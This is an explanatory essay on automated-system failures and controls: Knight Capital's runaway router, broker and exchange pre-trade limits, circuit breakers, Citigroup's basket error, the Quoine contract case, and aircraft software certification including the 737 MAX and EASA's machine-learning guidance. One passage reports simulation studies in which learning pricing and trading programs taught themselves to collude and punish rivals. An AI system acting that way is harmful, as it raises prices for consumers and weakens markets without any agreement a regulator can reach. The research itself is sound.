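The failure was in a program called a router, which took each incoming "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg, which now had nothing to stop it from sending orders.

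In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order that switched the function on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written rule requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed the mistake. The flag now started the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

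From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had time to investigate before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

Power Peg was set off by 212 customer orders, and the router kept buying or selling after it had filled each one. This produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per customer order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders had been filled, but the information never reached the router. Like the toaster on a timer, Power Peg acted without measuring the result, but it had no timer to stop it.

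Senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. No automatic control enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy, and the account mixed positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers too, so the flag began to start it there.

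By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 stocks, the price had moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. The firm later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

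A second technician might have caught the missing server. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control, much like the second gauge on a storage tank, could have stopped the router when it sent out more shares than customers had ordered, even if nobody knew that Power Peg existed. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group. In October 2011, the firm lost nearly $7.5 million after staff left test data in a live system. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could send mistaken orders. The 2012 failure is poor evidence that automatic trading limits don't work, because Knight hadn't connected the router to any limits that would have stopped it.

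### What a perfect specification would have prevented

In 2010 the fund's algorithm followed its user's instructions, which were poor. With a price limit, it would have slowed or stopped as the market fell, and the crash would probably have been milder or might not have happened that afternoon. But if the market had kept falling, the limit would have left the fund without the protection it wanted, which is a reason someone might deliberately omit one.

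Specifying any one program better would have done much less to prevent crashes caused by interactions between programs. Such crashes could have occurred even if every program had done exactly what its owner wanted. In 1987 each portfolio insurer's model could be right for its own fund, but it was dangerous for so many funds to follow similar models. An insurer could have limited its model's sales to what the market could absorb, but then it could not have promised its client a floor on the fund's value. The share-trading firms that withdrew from the market in 2010 were also following sensible rules.

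Interactions between firms are easier to control from outside, because an exchange can see orders from all of them. The five-second pause did not require anyone to know who was selling or why. It gave buyers time to return, and they did, although one recovery is not enough to tell what would have happened without the pause.

Knight's failure could also have occurred with perfectly specified trading rules. The new code handled its orders correctly on the seven servers that had it. The failure occurred because Knight missed the eighth server during the update, left the old code on it and reused Power Peg's flag for the new code. If Knight had given the new code its own flag, the eighth server would probably not have started Power Peg, even without the update.

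## Trading controls and legal responsibility since 2010

In November 2010, six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted the rule that Knight Capital later broke. Brokers had to comply from July 2011, about a year before Knight's router went wrong. More detailed European rules took effect in 2018. Automated trading is now subject to a series of controls, from tests before a program is released to records that investigators can replay. Most of these controls work even if nobody knows why the program sent an order.

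### Testing before release

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, governs firms that trade by algorithm in the EU. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. A firm must test a new or substantially changed algorithm away from its live systems, and the tests must cover unintended behaviour and stressed markets. Someone designated by senior management must review any material change to the live systems before it is made. Knight had no written rule requiring such a review. The firm must also record who made each change and who approved it.

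Before releasing an algorithm, the firm limits how many instruments the algorithm may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build and the number of exchanges it may use. Once a year, the firm checks that its systems can handle twice the busiest traffic of the previous six months.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, examined how firms stress-test their trading programs in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Some firms invented scenarios, some replayed real periods of market stress, and others did both. A replay can show how a program reacts to falling prices, but not how the program's own trades would affect those prices. In the flash crash of 2010, the market's response to automated selling caused much of the damage.

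### The broker's own limits

A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can reject an order before it reaches the market. By 2010, some American brokers were letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity without this check. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger of this "naked" access. A faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes.

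Rule 15c3-5 ended naked access. A broker must now block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, that appear to be mistakes, or that the customer isn't allowed to place. The broker must also restrict who can use the system and send its surveillance staff immediate reports of trades. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the limits, so a customer can't raise one that blocks its orders. There is a narrow exception for customers that are themselves registered brokers. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes brokers that have given up this control by letting an exchange set the financial limits for their orders.

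RTS 6 is more specific about the checks, requiring limits on each order's price, value and size, and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated staff member turns the strategy back on.

Suppose a customer's program sends an order to buy 15,000 shares at $51, when the last trade was at $50. With some made-up limits, the broker's checks would go like this:

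| Check | Limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 5% above the last trade, or $52.50 | $51 | Pass |
| Size | 20,000 shares | 15,000 shares | Pass |
| Value | $800,000 | 15,000 × $51 = $765,000 | Pass |
| Credit | $5 million in total | $4.5 million in use + $765,000 = $5.265 million | Reject |

The first three checks catch typing errors, such as a price of $510 or an extra zero on the quantity. The credit check also catches a program stuck in a loop. If the customer had used only $4.2 million of its credit, and the program kept buying 100 shares at $51, each order would be worth $5,100 and would pass the limits on price, size and value. But the broker would accept only 156 of them, because the next one would exceed the credit limit. The credit check works this way only if the broker counts orders as soon as it sends them, which RTS 6 requires.

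RTS 6 also requires a kill switch that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every exchange. To use it selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order. Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, so a kill switch could have prevented further trades at Knight, but the firm would still have been left with its unwanted shares. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to plan for their remaining positions and for shutting down without disrupting the market.

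### Checks at the exchange

Exchanges run their own checks on orders from all their members. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have arrangements for controlling orders, managing volatility, suspending a member's access and cancelling trades.

Even when an exchange correctly rejects an order, the rejection can lead to a costly mistake. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup's London business to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares simultaneously, which would have moved them between accounts without affecting the price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff saw only the rejected purchase in time. They split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, with no price limit and no matching sale. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning,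 and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large British financial firms, describes the incident in its *Final Notice* (2024).

A price band may still block an order that passes the exchange's checks. In the United States, the limit up-limit down system, introduced from 2013, prevents trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way for most of the day. If the average is $50, nobody can trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the best offer to sell stays at $47.50 for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes. If these bands had existed in 2010, Accenture's shares could not have fallen to a penny that afternoon.

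A market-wide circuit breaker pauses trading in all shares at once. The American version measures how far the S&P 500 index has fallen from the previous day's close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

### Do circuit breakers calm a market?

A pause in trading gives people time to find out what has happened and decide whether to buy. But investors who expect a pause may hurry to sell while they still can, and so trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing modelled a market in which some investors have borrowed to buy shares. As the market nears the threshold for a pause, these investors cut their holdings because they may not be able to trade later. In the model, the circuit breaker makes prices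 more volatile near the threshold and the market more likely to reach it.

On 1 January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January the market reached the first threshold, reopened, and reached the second within minutes. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the scheme that night. With only two percentage points between the thresholds, anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to do it at once, before the market closed for the day. But Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, and nobody can tell how far they would have fallen without the scheme.

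The American breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread:

| Date | Halt began (New York) | S&P 500's fall by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

The market never reached the 13% threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though the exchanges were in effect judging their own rules. On three of the four days, the index was down 7% within about five minutes of opening because prices had already collapsed overnight, so those days provide little evidence about whether people rush to sell as a threshold approaches. On 4 April 2025, after the announcement of new American tariffs, the S&P 500 fell about 6% without reaching 7%. This is slightly more informative,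 because the market came near a threshold and selling did not push it the rest of the way, but it is only one day.

Trading pauses in single shares have a mixed record too. On the morning of 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading in 471 American shares and exchange-traded funds a total of 1,278 times. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it owns, but they struggled to value funds while some of those shares were not trading.

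The evidence supports using trading pauses to remedy a brief shortage of buyers, such as the one in 2010. There is less reason to expect them to help when investors have decided that shares are worth less. Pause thresholds set too close together probably make things worse.

### Surveillance and records

Limits on price and size do little against spoofing because an order that a trader plans to cancel can look ordinary, so firms also have to look for patterns. RTS 6 requires an automated surveillance system that covers all of a firm's orders, can replay them, and produces alerts about possible manipulation by the next trading day. Alerts about disorderly trading must come within five seconds. In the United States, regulators took months to reconstruct the 2010 crash, and in 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a single database of orders across the market.

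### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order was for a basket, a group of shares traded together, that tracked an index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

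According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader then checked a field that should have shown the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, but most were soft blocks, which a trader can override. One soft block was about the basket's total value but gave no figure because market data was missing. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click. A final window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

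| Stage | Shares in the basket | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading algorithm | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still available to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | | $1.4 billion |

The sales were about 0.3% of the basket, but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

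The hard blocks checked the order for each share separately, but the mistake was in the basket's total value. The limit for each order was $2 billion, and the 291 orders that passed averaged about $670 million. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the whole basket since 2013, and by 2022 that limit was $4 billion. The FCA found that the same limit in London would have cancelled the entire basket. Another control suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far. Citigroup had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because of the pandemic and had not reviewed it since, so the control suspended only eight orders.

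The algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day in small pieces, which hid the size of the mistake from the exchanges but gave people time to notice it. The team that normally watched the algorithm was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about large orders and didn't pass them on. Its staff rang other desks and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling. The trader noticed an odd figure on another screen and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it. A second monitoring team sent an email about 20 minutes after the sale was over.

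In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The fines were for weak controls and monitoring, not for the typing error. The PRA had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018. It also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately without following an order from one system into the next.

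### What supervisors have found since

Citigroup's mistake prompted European regulators to review pre-trade controls in 2024. *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets supervisor, ESMA, reports that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that practices differed and were "not always robust". The briefing is not binding, but some of its recommendations would address faults in Citigroup's system. It says that traders should not be able to override a hard block, even by splitting the order, and that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as typing the order again. Firms should apply limits to the original order as well as to the pieces it is split into, and keep a running total of the pieces, which would also catch a loop like Knight's.

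The FCA's 2025 review of ten firms that trade with their own money (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*) found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. But some had out-of-date policies or unsophisticated tests, and at some, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders. Two firms had to give formal assurances that they would improve.

This is encouraging, but the review relied mainly on firms' own assessments, documents and meetings. In 2018 Citigroup's internal auditors tested 19 controls in the business that later made the $444 billion mistake. They judged that all 19 were operating effectively, though they considered four badly designed. Testing existing controls can easily fail to reveal that a necessary control is missing.

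### Who answers for the machine

Regulators hold the firm responsible for what its trading software does. An American broker is responsible for every order sent under its identity, including those from a customer's program. A European firm remains fully responsible for software it has bought or outsourced. To fine Citigroup, regulators had to show that its controls were inadequate, but not that anyone intended to disrupt the market.

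Contract law is harder to apply, because it sometimes depends on what a person knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted when two programs had made the contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program written by Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director. When the order book was empty or nearly empty, the program offered to sell the cryptocurrency ether for 10 bitcoin per unit. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

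On 19 April 2017 Quoine's pricing program failed because Quoine had not made necessary changes to its systems. The order book thinned out, and the platform automatically closed some customers' positions by buying ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's offer at about 250 times the usual rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms said that filled orders were irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

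Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because its customers had been mistaken about the price. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

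The majority started from the fact that both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Such a program does what its programmer set it to do, so the judges looked at what Boonen knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had expected that only a mistaken person would accept the 10-bitcoin price, and had set out to exploit such a mistake. They found that he had not. They also held that the customers' mistake was to assume that the platform would work properly, and that this was not a mistake about a term of the contract. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that Quoine lost by four judges to one.

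The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, agreed that the mistake did not concern a term, but thought the court could still set the contracts aside as a matter of fairness. Any human trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2 noticed when it looked at the trades the next morning, and emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine cancel trades resulting from such an obvious and fundamental mistake, provided they were easy to reverse and nobody else had relied on them.

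Mance's approach gives the more natural result for a price that was wrong by a factor of 250. But traders need to know quickly whether a trade stands. By the time Quoine reversed these trades, B2C2's program had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. The majority's rule also left the loss with Quoine, whose failure to maintain its systems had caused it.

### Strategies that no programmer chose

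*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when a non-deterministic program makes a contract. Deterministic programs can raise the same difficulty. A trained neural network can be deterministic once its training has stopped, yet no programmer chose its prices. Boonen could explain why he had picked 10 bitcoin, but the developer of a trained model may have specified only a goal, such as profit.

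Experiments have shown how far the result can be from anything a developer intended. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had simulated sellers set prices by Q-learning. In this method, the program estimates how much profit each price will bring in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes experiments, and it adjusts the estimate after each round. With made-up settings, the adjustment might be:

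new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimate for the next round)

If the old estimate is 100, the profit is 8 and the best estimate for the next round is 110, the new estimate is 101.25. The formula has no term for a rival. But each program received the previous round's prices as input, and over hundreds of thousands of rounds the programs typically learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, as human cartels do to enforce their agreed prices.

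In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that simulated trading programs could also learn to compete less. Some learned to avoid aggressive trading and to punish rivals when prices suggested that another program had traded aggressively. Others tried trading aggressively, lost money through bad luck, and wrongly gave it up for good. Because they all made this mistake, competition weakened and they earned high profits without any punishment.

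These experiments use simple markets and similar programs that have a long time to learn, while real competitors are more varied. The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. They had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices.

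Laws against collusion generally require an agreement or at least some contact between competitors, and these programs had neither. The majority's test in *Quoine* would not help much, because the programmers did not expect the outcome or design for it. Pre-trade limits would not catch it either, since each order could be an ordinary one at an ordinary price.

ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm whenever they retrain it, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. The AI Act doesn't currently classify AI trading as high-risk, so for now retesting mostly depends on the general trading rules. A firm that tests its program alone may miss collusion, which appears only when several programs trade together. Calvano and colleagues exposed it by making one program undercut the other and watching the response. A regulator could use the same test,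 but it would need to run competing firms' programs against each other, and the rules make each firm responsible for testing only its own.

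## Aircraft certification from written requirements to machine learning

Trading rules leave most of the testing to the firm that runs the program, but an aviation regulator must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. That approval depends on written requirements for what each piece of equipment should do. This approach works well for an autopilot, but much less well for software that learns from examples.

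### Worse failures have to be rarer

Engineers list what could go wrong with each function and how bad the result would be. Regulators then limit how often it may happen:

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted average per flight hour | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Much more work, perhaps some injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | A few people seriously hurt or killed | 10⁻⁷ | B |
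| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The catastrophic limit comes from accident records, as Britain's target for automatic landings did. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them:

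10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure of 100 was openly arbitrary. Regulators also ruled that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

As with the safety functions in chemical plants, numerical limits work for equipment that breaks down at random, but not for mistakes in software. Regulators instead assign each program a level, from A down to E (no effect on safety), and require more checking at higher levels.

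### Tracing every line of code

The usual standard for checking airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published at the end of 2011. It sets 71 objectives for a level A program and 26 for a level D program.

For an automatic landing, the aircraft's designers might require the nose to rise at 50 feet, a maneuver called the flare. Software engineers turn this into a requirement that the program start the flare if automatic landing is engaged and the radio height is below 50 feet. They break that down into more detailed requirements and then write the code. At the higher software levels, a reviewer must be able to follow the links between requirements and code in both directions. The program is incomplete if a requirement has no code, and the engineers must remove or justify any code that has no requirement. This kind of review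 would probably have caught Power Peg, the unused code that Knight Capital left in a live system for nine years.

Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests have exercised. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level A they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests for the flare:

| Automatic landing engaged | Below 50 feet | Flare should start |
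|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

If a programmer had typed "or" where the requirement has "and", the program would flare in all three tests and fail two of them. Tests chosen only to run every statement could have missed this error, because the first test alone runs them all.

DO-178C gives good grounds for believing that a program matches its requirements, but it doesn't produce a failure rate.

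### Why testing can't show a rate of one in a billion

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, examined whether a manufacturer could establish such a rate by running the software. By the rule used earlier for automatic landings, showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence takes

3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need 340 years. If one of them failed, the engineers would correct the program and then have a different program to test.

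Butler and Finelli also considered shortcuts. Statisticians can predict a program's reliability from how quickly new bug discoveries slow during testing, but this still requires far too much testing at these rates. Separate teams could instead write the same program and have the versions vote, much as an autopilot's three channels do. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program through a million test cases each. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than independent failures would explain. Proving that versions are independent enough for an airliner would also take an impossible amount of testing.

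Regulators therefore accept a disciplined process, although they would prefer a measurement. The process is good at finding code that departs from its requirements, but it is much weaker when the requirements are wrong.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had bigger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the nose was very high, the engines produced extra lift that made the control column feel too light to meet the certification rules. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which turned the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down.

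At first, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, when sensors showed both a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and a strong acceleration. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, test flights showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed, so Boeing dropped the acceleration condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

After these changes, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could activate MCAS, which used only one of the aircraft's two sensors on each flight. MCAS took about nine seconds to move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees, at about 0.27 degrees a second. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up, MCAS waited five seconds and started again if the reading was still high. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, so repeated activations could move the stabiliser well beyond it.

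Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and begin to correct it within about four seconds. That rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor, which the rule about single failures would have prohibited under a "catastrophic" rating. Boeing kept the "major" rating when it gave MCAS more authority.

Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption about pilots. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and that the pilot had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's simulator tests also moved the stabiliser without reproducing the other effects of a failed sensor, such as a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed readings disagreed. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS.

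On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew with a similar false reading did switch off the stabiliser's electric motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

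Some pilots responded roughly as Boeing had assumed. The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, and that crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor and reached their destination. A hypothetical calculation shows that the design could be too dangerous even if nearly all crews managed this. If a sensor fault triggered MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours and 99 in 100 crews coped, one aircraft would crash every ten million flight hours, which is 100 times the maximum rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the unmodified design could cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, but the airliners kept flying while Boeing worked on a correction.

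### What investigators found and Congress changed

The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alarms would affect pilots' responses. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers account for such alarms in their safety assessments and to find better ways of checking assumptions about pilots.

A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, published the following month, focused on the approval process. Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in its certification documents, and information about the system was scattered among them. The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, and knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The reviewers also found signs that Boeing had unduly pressured some of these employees.

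In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and about significant changes to such systems. The FAA must approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and can fine companies that interfere with them. The law also limits how far the FAA may delegate the approval of new safety-critical features before it has reviewed the assumptions behind them, including those about pilots.

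Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once for each high reading and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column.

In both crashes, MCAS did what its requirements specified, with no coding error, so perfectly tracing the code to those requirements would not have prevented the dives. The written requirements did help afterwards, because investigators could identify the decision to rely on one sensor and engineers could reverse it.

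### Software without a requirement for each behaviour

Suppose a company wants a camera system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. It can require the system to locate the runway to within a few metres, but it can't write down what wet concrete looks like from every angle at dusk. So engineers train a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures. Training sets the network's many numerical weights, which determine how it behaves.

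Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people can't interpret a neural network's weights, so they can't link them directly to requirements. Measuring how much of the program the tests have exercised also becomes pointless. Every neuron does something on every input, so a single picture can give 100% coverage. The engineers learned something from each of the three flare tests, but they would learn almost nothing from measuring a network's coverage.

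Training usually takes place on powerful computers, while the aircraft runs the finished network on a much smaller one. The two may round numbers differently, for example, so engineers must check that the installed network still behaves like the one they trained. (The three engineers work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, which all have an interest in getting such systems approved.)

People in the field disagree about whether this software is random. *WG-114*, the web page of the EUROCAE working group writing a standard for it, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", but Bezzecchi and colleagues call the outputs "neither random nor unpredictable". They are right about a network whose training has stopped, since the same picture will normally produce the same answer. But a slightly different picture may produce a very different answer, and no document specifies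 which differences matter.

### EASA's substitute for written requirements

EASA still requires developers to specify what a system is for and how well it should perform. It also wants evidence about the conditions of use and the learning itself, to connect that specification to the trained weights.

The developer begins by declaring an operational domain, the range of conditions the system should handle. The AI part has a more detailed version, called the operational design domain, a term borrowed from driving. One question EASA (2026) suggested to Asian and Pacific regulators is "What should the system not be used for?" A hypothetical domain for the runway camera might include daylight, at least 5 km of visibility and paved runways between 30 and 60 metres wide. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog essay on EASA's latest guidance, the agency treats the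 domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who can't trace an output to a requirement can at least show that it occurred in conditions the developer had declared.

Then the developer has to show that the data cover the domain, which quickly gets harder as the number of relevant conditions grows. If five conditions matter and each has four ranges, the developer needs pictures for 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. With ten conditions, there are more than a million. The developer also has to check the labels and keep some pictures out of training to test the network on pictures it has not seen. EASA asks for a numerical bound on how much worse the network may perform on new data than on its training data. MLEAP, a research project EASA supported, looked for practical ways to show this.

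A declared domain is a weaker guarantee than a requirement because it covers only the conditions somebody thought of. A network may react to something else in the picture, such as a new pattern of road markings beside the airport. EASA therefore also expects monitoring in service for declining performance, unexpected behaviour or changes in the data the system receives. Developers must provide for recording data, which investigators can use after an accident, and must assess the effects of moving the network to different hardware.

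EASA wants pilots to get explanations of the network's actions that they can use at the time, and engineers and investigators to get the technical detail. It also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", as the cockpit accidents of the 1990s had shown.

### AI levels 0 to 3

EASA ranks AI by how the work is divided between the system and its user. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) set out the plan for writing guidance on each level, and the essay by mefby describes the current subdivisions:

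| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information in the background | Have no direct contact with it |
| 1A | Improves what a person can perceive | Make every decision |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Make every decision |
| 2A | Decides and acts to help the user reach a goal | Oversee it and can override it |
| 2B | Works with the user towards a shared goal | Oversee it and can override it |
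| 3A | Has full authority to decide and act | Can step in from a distance when alerted |
| 3B | Has full authority to decide and act | Take no part |

Like other automation scales, these levels don't show how much harm a mistake would do, so EASA rates the severity of failures separately. A level 1 system that gives a pilot bad advice at a critical moment could need more checking than a level 3 system that sorts maintenance photographs.

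For now, the severity of a possible failure limits the use of AI in aircraft more than the level of automation does. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying that it will initially accept only AI components trained in advance on labelled examples, and none at software levels A or B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. EASA's reason is that it has little experience of such software in service and no agreed way of assuring it at those levels.

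Butler and Finelli's arithmetic suggests that this is a sensible place to draw the line. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit for a major failure, takes 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft could log those hours in about four months of continuous running, or a few years of spare-time testing. The limit for hazardous failures, 10⁻⁷, would take 30 million hours. Evidence from use could therefore provide much of the support for certification at levels C and D, where the process evidence for a network is still unproven, but very little at levels A and B. The calculation assumes that test conditions match those in service, which developers of learned software find hard to show.

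### The FAA starts with individual projects

EASA began with general guidance, while the FAA prefers to learn from specific applications. The FAA agrees with an applicant on what evidence a particular system needs and records the agreement in an "issue paper". The agency's 2024 AI roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, whose training has stopped, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. Only learned AI is eligible for early approval.

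Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such project, in which Collins Aerospace built a small neural network to recommend fuel-saving altitudes to airline pilots. Collins deliberately chose a function at level D, where a wrong recommendation would waste some fuel but the pilot would still choose the altitude. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

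The network replaced a conventional algorithm that needed much more computing. That presumably made the network unusually easy to test, because engineers could run the old algorithm on any input and compare the answers. No such algorithm exists for the runway camera, so people have to supply the right answers by labelling pictures. The Collins project is good evidence that the existing process can handle a neural network, but weaker evidence that it can handle the networks manufacturers most want, which do things ordinary code can't.

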